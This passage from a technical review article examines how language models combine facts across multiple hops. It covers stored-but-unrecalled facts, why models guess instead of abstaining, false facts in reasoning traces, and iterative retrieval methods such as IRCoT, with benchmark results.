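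Evidence from larger models supports part of this explanation. Back-patching suggests that later layers sometimes lack facts that earlier layers have. But Shi found a different fault in models that had learned a person's new citizenship through fine-tuning. In a two-hop question, the hidden state for "that person's country" still tended to resemble the one for the old country. Shi replaced it with the state that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, so the network could often complete the second hop once it had the right bridge entity in a usable form. This doesn't contradict the symbolic experiment, because the second-hop facts came from the models' original training, which may have included examples that combined them.

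Models may not work through longer questions in a strict order of hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On average, the final answer first became readable at about layer 4, and the first bridge entity at about layer 6. They didn't see this reversal in two-hop questions. An early readable answer might come from a shortcut, or the model might not use it. When Liu and colleagues disrupted the early states at the end of the question, the effect was much weaker in Llama 3 than in the older GPT-J.

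Looping is also no longer limited to toy models. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights made-up facts about people, boxes and colors, followed by questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?". The larger model got 65% of these two-hop questions right after one pass and 99.5% after three. It answered nearly all the one-hop questions after a single pass, so the extra passes mainly helped it join facts. Because the facts were in the prompt, this result is more relevant to reading retrieved text than to recalling facts from memory.

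Mu and Wang also tried to find which part of the later passes corrected the first pass's errors. In attention, each token has a query, a list of numbers that determines how much it draws on each token before it. They replaced the first pass's queries at the end of the prompt with those from the third pass. In the larger model, this corrected the answers to 97% of the made-up questions that the first pass had got wrong and the third had got right. Queries from a different question corrected only 21%. The effect was much weaker on natural questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, where the corresponding figures were 34% and 19%, and the smaller model showed no clear effect.

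## Facts that are stored but not recalled, and what is invented in their place

Tests of latent reasoning usually count a fact as known if the model can answer a direct question about it. But a model that fails the direct question may still have the fact in its weights. It might fail to name Stevie Wonder's mother when asked, yet write "Lula Mae Hardaway" when continuing a biography that leads up to her name. The reasoning chain still breaks at that hop because the model doesn't recall the fact, even though it is stored.

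Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They built WikiProfile, a test set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. They asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, with and without written reasoning, and collected eight answers to each question.

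Two of the ten questions test storage. In one, the model has to continue the article's text from the point where the answer would appear. It sees the text before that point, typically about 100 words. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of that text. The model can't reason in writing, which makes it harder to work the answer out from other facts. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the answers to either question are right.

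Another four questions test recall without giving the model the article's text. Two follow the article's order and two reverse it, for instance by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four. The remaining questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering without written reasoning, and 11–12% when answering with it. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the version with one billion weights had failed to store 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion, 23%. As storage improved, a larger share of the errors came from facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall.

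The recall test is stricter than the storage test because a model has to pass all four questions rather than only one of two. This makes the gap look larger than it would be for a single hop, which requires recalling a fact only once and in one direction. When the questions followed the article's order, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. Even at that rate, two hops with independent errors would both succeed only 69% of the time.

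### Rare facts and reversed questions

Researchers have often blamed errors about obscure subjects on missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues tested this by comparing facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without written reasoning:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts stored** | 99.5% | 94.5% |
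| **Stored facts recalled** | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled, about 84% for popular pages and 60% for obscure ones. Storing obscure facts as reliably as popular ones would raise the 60% only to 63%, while recalling them as reliably would raise it to 80%. Most of the difference for this model therefore comes from recall. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, though, so storage may matter more for facts that appear only in specialist documents.

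Reversed questions cause a similar problem. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?", a weakness known as the reversal curse. The "Superstition" question could trigger it if a model learned about Hardaway mainly from text that introduces her by name and then calls her Stevie Wonder's mother, because asking for the name of Wonder's mother reverses that order. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts on reversed questions, about nine percentage points less than on questions in the original order.

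The difference disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them. But when "Oasis" is among the options, a model could instead identify it by recalling where Oasis first played, which would require only a stored link from the band to the club.

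### How written reasoning recovers a fact

Written reasoning helped on WikiProfile even though its questions have only one hop and so don't require joining facts. With it, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from obscure pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

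In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. They used two sets of 1,000 short factual questions: SimpleQA-Verified, which is difficult and varied, and EntityQuestions, which is built from templates. Part of the benefit came from extra computation, as with the filler tokens that help models join facts. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

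The content of the reasoning also mattered. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning, but when it could reason, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and put the facts it had recalled into the prompt, leaving out any that gave away the answer. The model again named Birendra. Across both test sets, such lists of facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

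Writing down related facts can therefore help a model recall a stored one. But the model produces those related facts from memory too, and some may be false.

### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model that can't recall a fact often answers instead of abstaining. One comes from the initial training on large amounts of text, and the other from the way developers score models afterward.

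Their argument about initial training compares producing a true statement with recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. A language model can take this test if it labels a statement "true" whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements when it writes is tied to its error rate on this test:

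false statements ≥ 2 × test errors − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures a basic mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and initial training tends to keep it small. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, no method can tell the right date from the others. The model will then make many errors on the test, so it must also produce many false dates.

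A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly, such as national capitals. It is therefore consistent with the high storage rates on WikiProfile, whose facts come from a source that developers probably favor in training and that many other texts repeat.

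The result applies to a model after its initial training. Later training can teach the model to abstain, so false answers are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage developers from teaching models to abstain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Of ten influential tests they examined, only one gave any credit for abstaining.

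A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

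Long chains make this threshold harder to meet. The table shows the expected score for answering when a model gets each hop right with 90% probability and errors are independent.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| **50%** | 1 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| **75%** | 3 | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.38 |
| **90%** | 9 | −0.90 | −1.71 | −2.44 |

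With a penalty of three points, the model should answer the two-hop question and abstain on the longer ones, even though it is equally sure of every hop. It would need to be about 93% sure of each hop to justify answering a four-hop question. A model that checked its confidence in each hop but not in the whole chain would answer too often.

A later paper from the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that scoring models only on accuracy can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the 4,326-question set behind SimpleQA-Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. Its lower accuracy didn't reflect less knowledge, since GPT-5-mini scored 21.8%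 and o4-mini 20.2% when the instructions told both models to make their best guess.

The group also tried a simple way to reduce false answers on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would be a worse result on an ordinary test. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

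Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. These experiments show that common scoring favors guessing, but not how much of a model's tendency to guess comes from developers training and choosing models to do well on tests scored this way.

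### Signals for answering and abstaining

In the work that replaced Texas with California, Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for declining a question, which were active by default. Other features, which responded to familiar names, suppressed them. The model therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

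The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Claude recognized the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one by other people. Multi-hop questions could cause the same error, because the bridge entity is often better known than the answer. A model might recognize Stevie Wonder's name, fail to recall his mother's, and name someone anyway. However, Lindsey and colleagues tested only a few prompts on one model, and these weren't multi-hop questions.

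Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, ran a larger test on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some questions had no known answer. Others came with a text that lacked the answer, including MuSiQue questions with one of the supporting documents removed. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The higher score predicted what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

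On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). They also leaned toward abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones, so making them more cautious would reduce the first error but increase the second.

Nguyen and colleagues traced these scores to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the networks still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

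The network contained better information than its behavior suggested. A small classifier that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, about 12 percentage points better than choosing by the models' own scores. The classifier was trained on examples, but it also outperformed those scores on two question sets that weren't in its training data.

This evidence covers questions that the model can't answer from its memory or the text provided. It doesn't cover the facts that WikiProfile classed as stored but not recalled, where the right answer is in the weights. The experiments don't show whether a model's signal to abstain is weaker or stronger in those cases.

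### False facts on the way to an answer

A model that reasons in writing can invent intermediate facts as well as the answer. To study how these inventions relate to the final answer, Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) for each question in their two test sets. They extracted the facts from every trace and had a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact with a web search. They discarded traces whose facts it couldn't verify. In a small sample checked by people, its verdicts were almost always right.

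They called a trace clean if all its facts were true. One false fact was enough to put a trace in the other group.

| Final answers that were correct | After a clean trace | After a trace with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA-Verified** | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| **EntityQuestions** | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this difference must come from the questions. Questions about obscure people, for example, are more likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean traces and ten traces with a false fact, and dropped those where every answer was right or every answer was wrong. For each question left, they plotted accuracy after clean traces against accuracy after traces with a false fact, then fitted a straight line. The slope should be about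 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that false facts go with worse answers even on the same question.

A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation can also produce one. Suppose the questions' true accuracy rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and false facts had no effect. Estimating those rates from only ten clean traces per question would still reduce the slope to about 0.83, and using 50 would reduce it to about 0.96. The average difference in accuracy on the same question would be a clearer measure.

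Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. On some attempts, a model may start from the wrong person and then get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong. Longer traces also have more chances to include an error, and a model may write more when it is less likely to answer correctly. To test for a cause, researchers could change one true fact in a trace to a false one, or correct a false one, and have the model answer again from that point.

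The researchers also estimated how much a system would gain by choosing better traces. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only traces that stated some facts raised the scores to 30.2% and 58.4%, and keeping only those whose facts were all true raised them to 31.3% and 59.8%. These gains are much smaller than the differences in the table, which suggests that much of those differences came from easy questions having more clean traces. The method also needs a search to check every fact, and a system that can search that often could look up the answer instead.

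False facts in a trace may do more harm when developers use the trace for training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely, including any false statements in them. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way and found a false fact in roughly 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning.

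The models learned some of these falsehoods. After training had rewarded a trace containing a false fact, the models chose that fact in a multiple-choice question 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the false fact later in the trace. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points. When "None of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the training. Choosing a false fact from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't show how often the models would state it in ordinary answers.

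### Errors carried from one hop to the next

Most of the questions in the trace audit had a single hop, including those from all the EntityQuestions templates and 903 of the 1,000 in SimpleQA-Verified. In a single-hop question, the intermediate facts are only reminders, so a model may reach the right answer even if one of them is false. In a multi-hop question, the next step depends on the bridge entity, so an error there should be more likely to make the answer wrong.

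Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Omanic*. They prepared 967 four-hop questions and listed the separate hops and their answers for each. One question asks which political party was founded in a certain country a certain number of years before 1968. The model has to identify the country from the author of *Candida* (Bernard Shaw, from Ireland) and work out the number from how many three-person committees seven people can form (35). The answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

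The researchers gave the models each hop as a multiple-choice question. In one version, the models received the correct answers to the earlier hops, and in the other they had to continue from their own answers. Without written reasoning, they got the last hop wrong 28.3% of the time when given the correct answers and 33.0% of the time when using their own. Because only the earlier answers changed, this is better evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones than the comparison of traces.

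The 4.7-point difference looks small partly because the earlier answers were usually right. Three models got each of the first three hops right about 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, about a third of the chains would contain at least one wrong answer before the last hop, and accuracy on those chains would drop by about 14 points. Even that may understate the harm in ordinary use, since a model given four options can guess correctly. But the last hop was hard even when the earlier answers were correct, so inherited errors explain only a small part of its failures.

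Omanic also shows that written reasoning helps little when a model cannot answer most of the hops. When models could answer all four hops separately, they got about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning, and reasoning added 21.9 points. When they got three of the four hops wrong, it added nothing.

Gu and colleagues scored the answer to each hop but did not check every statement in the models' free-form reasoning. A multi-hop version of the trace audit would need to check each statement and separate false bridge entities from false asides.

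Some evidence also suggests that getting one hop right can encourage a model to invent the next. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions with retrieved passages, adding the correct answers to none, one, two or all three of the hops. Its measure of confident false answers rose from 0.613 with no added answers to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three, where it was no longer statistically distinguishable from chance. The initial rise is small for a sample of this size and may be noise. If it holds up, a system that looks up only the first missing fact could make a false final answer sound more certain.

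## Searching again after each reasoning step

A retrieval system has to find a fact for every hop, and a single search often finds only the first. Searching with the "Superstition" question returns mainly passages about the song, because the entry for Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula Mae Hardaway, may share only the word "mother" with the question. If the entry refers to Wonder as her son instead, it may share no useful word.

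Including the bridge entity's name in a second search can greatly raise the BM25 score of the passage needed. Suppose the rarity weights are 8 for "Superstition", 7 for "Stevie", 6 for "Wonder" and 3 each for "singer" and "mother", with k at 1.5 and every passage of average length. For the original question, a passage that contains the song's title three times and "singer" once scores 6.5. An entry that calls Hardaway "the mother of Stevie Wonder" scores only 1.2, the same as any other passage that contains "mother" once. In a second search for "Stevie Wonder's mother", that entry scores 6.4. Passages that repeat Wonder's name may still rank above it, but it now ranks above passages that match only the word "mother".

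A retriever that compares meanings might find Hardaway on the first try if its training linked the song to Wonder, but its weights are less likely to contain that link for an obscure song. According to *STRIDE* (2026), when a single search fails on a multi-hop question, it has usually missed intermediate evidence. Some newer tests are designed to make this problem worse. *T-Search* (2026) reports that the questions in BrowseComp, one such test, don't contain the words a searcher needs, so a system has to discover an entity that the question never names.

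### How IRCoT alternates searching and reasoning

Researchers had trained systems to search in several rounds since at least 2019. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, showed that a general language model could do this without extra training, given some worked examples in its prompt. Their method, IRCoT, uses each sentence of the model's written reasoning as the next search query:

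1. BM25 searches with the question and returns a few paragraphs, between two and eight depending on the setting.
2. The model reads the question, all the paragraphs so far and any reasoning it has already written, then writes the next sentence. If it writes more than one, the program keeps only the first.
3. BM25 searches with that sentence and adds the results to the collection, which can hold up to 15 paragraphs.
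4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the model reaches eight steps.
5. The model reads the whole collection and answers the question afresh. The researchers found that this worked better than taking the answer from the reasoning written during the search.

For the "Superstition" question, the model might first write "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder." The next search includes Wonder's name, but it also includes the song's title and lacks the word "mother", so passages about the song may rank above the one about Hardaway. Many later systems have the model write a query for the missing fact instead.

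Khot and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and IIRC. IIRC questions are about a passage that leaves out information found on other Wikipedia pages. The researchers compared IRCoT with a single search, and both methods could return up to 15 paragraphs. The table shows how many points IRCoT added to recall (the percentage of needed paragraphs that the search found) and to the F1 score of the answers. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and Flan-T5, an open Google model, had 11 billion.

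| Test set | GPT-3, recall | GPT-3, answer F1 | Flan-T5, recall | Flan-T5, answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | +11.3 | +7.1 | +7.9 | +9.4 |
| **2WikiMultihopQA** | +22.6 | +13.2 | +14.3 | +15.3 |
| **MuSiQue** | +12.5 | +7.1 | +3.5 | +5.0 |
| **IIRC** | +21.2 | none | +10.2 | +2.5 |

GPT-3's answers on IIRC did not improve when it received much better evidence. It scored about as well from memory, so Khot and colleagues think it probably already knew the relevant facts. Better retrieval helps only when the new passages contain something the model doesn't know.

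Good searching could also make up for a smaller model. A Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters gave better answers with IRCoT than GPT-3 did with a single search. The smallest version, with 0.2 billion parameters, found more of the evidence with IRCoT than with a single search, but its answers didn't improve. The searches were easier than they would be on the open web, though, because for 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue the researchers searched only the paragraphs that came with the questions.

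The researchers also read GPT-3's reasoning chains for 40 questions from each set and counted those with at least one false fact. Reasoning from memory produced the most such chains, reasoning after one search produced fewer, and IRCoT produced the fewest. Compared with a single search, IRCoT reduced the count by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA. These percentages are rough because the samples are small and the researchers judged the chains themselves.

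One question in the comparison asks for the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong, a 19th-century queen of Korea. From memory, GPT-3 named the wrong husband, King Gojong, and then correctly gave Gojong's father. After a single search, it named a king from the 15th century. With IRCoT, it identified her husband as King Heonjong and correctly answered that his father was Crown Prince Hyomyeong.

The extra searches take more computation, because the program has to run the model again for every sentence. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes a system that sends several queries at each step and merges the results, so it needs fewer steps than the earlier system Search-R1. This suits comparisons, since a program can look up Michael Jordan's teams and Kobe Bryant's at the same time. It helps less with a chain, where the program has to find the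 singer before it can look up the singer's mother. *T-Search* reduces computation by using a fairly small model to search and return ranked passages, which any other model can then use to answer.

### Retrieval compared with further training

Developers can also supply missing facts by training the model further, which would avoid searching. Yang and colleagues tried this in their test on events from 2024, where retrieval raised accuracy from 28–33% to 65–75%. Training the same three models on Wikipedia articles about those events, using the usual next-word prediction, raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, to 32–39%. This was 33 to 36 points below retrieval.

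The pattern was similar on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each. Training on a collection of 17 million science sentences changed accuracy by between −1 and +2 points, depending on the model and the subject. Retrieving from the same collection added 24 to 36 points.

This was a weak form of further training, however. It adjusted only a small set of added weights, and it probably presented most facts in very few wordings, whereas Balesni and colleagues used 30 for each invented fact. It may also have left out much of the text. Yang and colleagues split the 2024 articles into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens, but their general settings cut off every training sequence at 300. If that limit applied here, the models were trained on less than 40% of the articles' text. More thorough training might store more of the facts, but the models would still have to combine them.

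Training on questions with answers scored 81% to 88% on the 2024 events, better than retrieval. But the training and test questions came from the same short passages, so a model could see nearly the same question in both, even though DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions. The model could also learn what correct options tend to look like. Developers who want a model to handle this week's news don't usually have thousands of answered questions about it.

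The retrieval system in this experiment searched only once and kept the four best passages, which was often enough because a single passage could contain the facts for every hop. The results therefore favor looking up new facts over this kind of training, but they give no evidence for or against searching repeatedly.

### Repeated retrieval compared with ideal evidence

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested whether further searches are unnecessary if one search could return exactly the right text. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) They used 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops that draw on research papers, a database of chemicals and Wikipedia.

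Eleven models answered questions under three conditions: from memory, with ideal evidence, and with repeated retrieval. The ideal evidence was the paragraphs used to generate the question, one per hop, with no distractors. Even for four-hop questions, it was only about 750 tokens long.

For repeated retrieval, the researchers allowed up to five searches. The first used the question itself as the query and returned ten passages. The model then wrote a partial answer and either sent a new query or finished. At each later step, the prompt included the ten newest passages and at most two from each earlier search, which kept it from filling up with old text.

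The 11 models averaged 37.2% from memory, 69.1% with ideal evidence and 80.9% with repeated retrieval. Every model did better with repeated retrieval than with ideal evidence, with gains ranging from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 points for GPT-4o.

Written reasoning seems to explain most of this result. GPT-4o answered immediately, in about 10 tokens, when it was given the ideal evidence, but it wrote about 450 tokens of queries, partial answers and conclusions when it retrieved repeatedly. To make the comparison fairer, Astaraki and colleagues gave three models the ideal evidence again and told them to reason step by step.

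| Model | Memory | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, step by step | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard** | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode** | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction closed 78% to 85% of the gap. This fits the earlier tests of latent reasoning, in which models that had the facts they needed often failed to combine them unless they wrote out the steps. The difference claimed in the title is only 3 or 4 points when the model reasons in writing in both conditions.

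Longer answers don't explain all of the remaining difference, since the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less with repeated retrieval than with step-by-step reasoning over the ideal evidence. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that a model reasons better when it gets the evidence for one hop at a time, and that new passages let it correct an early mistake. Repeated searches might also help by finding text outside the ideal paragraphs, such as a second passage that states a fact more plainly. Giving a model the ideal paragraphs one by one would help separate these explanations.

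The evidence that models correct their mistakes is ambiguous. On the second search, GPT-4o's query omitted the main chemical names in its partial answer 47.2% of the time. All the models omitted such names less often on later searches. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as models abandoning weak first guesses and settling on the right chain. But a model that lost track of a correct bridge entity would also omit its name.

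Repeated retrieval still left many errors. On questions that each model couldn't answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the searches found something about every hop and 49.2% when they missed at least one. Models also stopped too early. When they answered with too little evidence and before making one search per hop, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 74.2% when they stopped at a suitable point. Searching for too long did little harm to accuracy (73.2%), though it used more computation. Some of these gaps must reflect differences in question difficulty, because a hard question can cause both a failed search and a wrong answer.

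The retrieved text contained the right answer for 87.3% of the questions the model got wrong. The model instead chose another name from the passages, gave a vague description or mixed several substances together. More searching would not fix these errors, and the extra passages might cause more.

Retrieval also led models to miss an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Since the models answered about 37 questions in 100 correctly from memory, retrieval made roughly 2.5 correct answers per 100 questions wrong and corrected about 46 wrong ones. A selector that always chose correctly between memory and repeated retrieval would therefore have scored only about 2.5 points more than repeated retrieval alone. This set of questions favors retrieval, though, because general-purpose models have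 learned relatively little specialist chemistry.

Repeated retrieval increased accuracy, but the models wrote, on average, between six and seven times as many tokens as they did with ideal evidence.

### What the FACTS scores can show

Leading models can now manage repeated searches themselves. FACTS, a group of tests from Google, measures both this ability and recall from memory. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same web search tool and found that each averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 3.4, so more searching did not necessarily mean better answers.

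The table gives scores for eight models on the closed-book part, called FACTS Parametric, and on FACTS Search. The top row comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both parts on March 25, 2026. The other rows date from December 2025.

| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 78.9% | 85.6% |
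| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| **GPT-5** | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| **Grok 4** | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.7% | 60.0% |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between their columns does not measure the benefit of searching. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that difference is less than one point. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions about single facts, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers made sure that Wikipedia contains each answer, then kept only questions that five open models all got wrong.

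FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts. About half began as simple questions about obscure subjects, and the researchers replaced each subject's name with a description. In their illustration, "the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse", which adds a hop. Other questions combine facts from several documents or from Google's database of facts, and people wrote the rest to be hard to answer with a single search.

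The researchers then removed every FACTS Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching. Its closed-book score on the remaining questions was therefore zero, and searching raised it to 60%. Subtracting the two columns would give a gain of only 29 points. The results don't include other models' closed-book scores on these questions, so the true benefit of searching for those models is unknown.

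GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the Parametric questions but only 22.5% of the Search questions, so the large difference between its Parametric and Search results is partly because it answers more often when it can search.

A fair measurement of the effect of search would ask the same questions with search off and on. Cheng and colleagues did this for the two-hop questions while building the test, and the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Comparing two models on one part of FACTS is also fair, since both get the same questions. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book part and 55% fewer on the search part.

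### Which closed-book errors retrieval repairs

Retrieval works best when the model has a sound plan but lacks a fact. The questions about 2024 events show this for recent facts, and the chemistry questions for rare ones. When the 11 models answered the 1,186 chemistry questions from memory, there were 356 that none of them got right. With repeated retrieval, there were only 21. Retrieval can also supply a fact that the model has stored but can't recall, though writing out the reasoning may recover it with less computation.

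A wrong plan is harder to repair. A model might misread the question about Queen Hyojeong's father-in-law and look for her own father. Every search could then succeed, and every sentence in the reasoning could be true, but the final answer would still be wrong. *SEARCH-R* (2026) criticizes IRCoT and similar methods for not strictly controlling how the model reasons, so its steps can drift away from the question.

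Retrieval also doesn't correct a wrong bridge entity if the model bases its next search on it. In the chemistry experiment, models sometimes settled on a similar but wrong group of substances and carried the mistake into later queries. This happened on 11% of questions for GPT-5 and 24% for Mistral Large. Across all the models, accuracy was 30.9% when it happened and 84.8% when it didn't, again counting only questions they couldn't answer from memory.

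IRCoT reduces this risk by searching once before the model writes anything, so the prompt probably includes passages about "Superstition" when the model names the singer. But one of those passages may be about Jeff Beck's version. If the model then writes that Beck is the singer, the next search will be for Beck, and an accurate passage about his mother will seem to support the wrong answer.

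## Passages that leave out a step or distract

For the "Superstition" question, a search might return several articles about the song that name Stevie Wonder as the singer but never mention his mother. The model then has the bridge entity but not his mother's name, so it has to abstain, search again or rely on memory. Or the search might return a distractor, such as an article about the 1973 version by Beck, Bogert and Appice, which suggests Jeff Beck as the bridge entity.

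When the retrieved passages leave out a step, the model needs more text, but adding text may make distraction worse because the model has to ignore irrelevant material it has already read.

### Judging whether the text is sufficient

A wrong answer based on retrieved text may come from missing information or from poor use of the text. To tell these apart, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. They call a text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. For a multi-hop question, it must contain every link. If the question is where Bob was born, a text saying that his mother was born in New York is not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all her children were born in New York.

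Passages can count as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a wrong one. If they wrongly presented Beck as the singer of "Superstition" and named his mother, they would be sufficient unless another passage contradicted them. The definition was designed so that a working system could apply it without knowing the official answer. As a result, a sufficiency check can detect that the passages don't name the singer's mother, but it may not detect that they identify the wrong singer.

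Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and one worked example, then had it judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 question-text pairs, compared with 81% for checking whether the official answer appeared in the text. None of the pairs came from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, so Gemini's accuracy on those sets is less certain.

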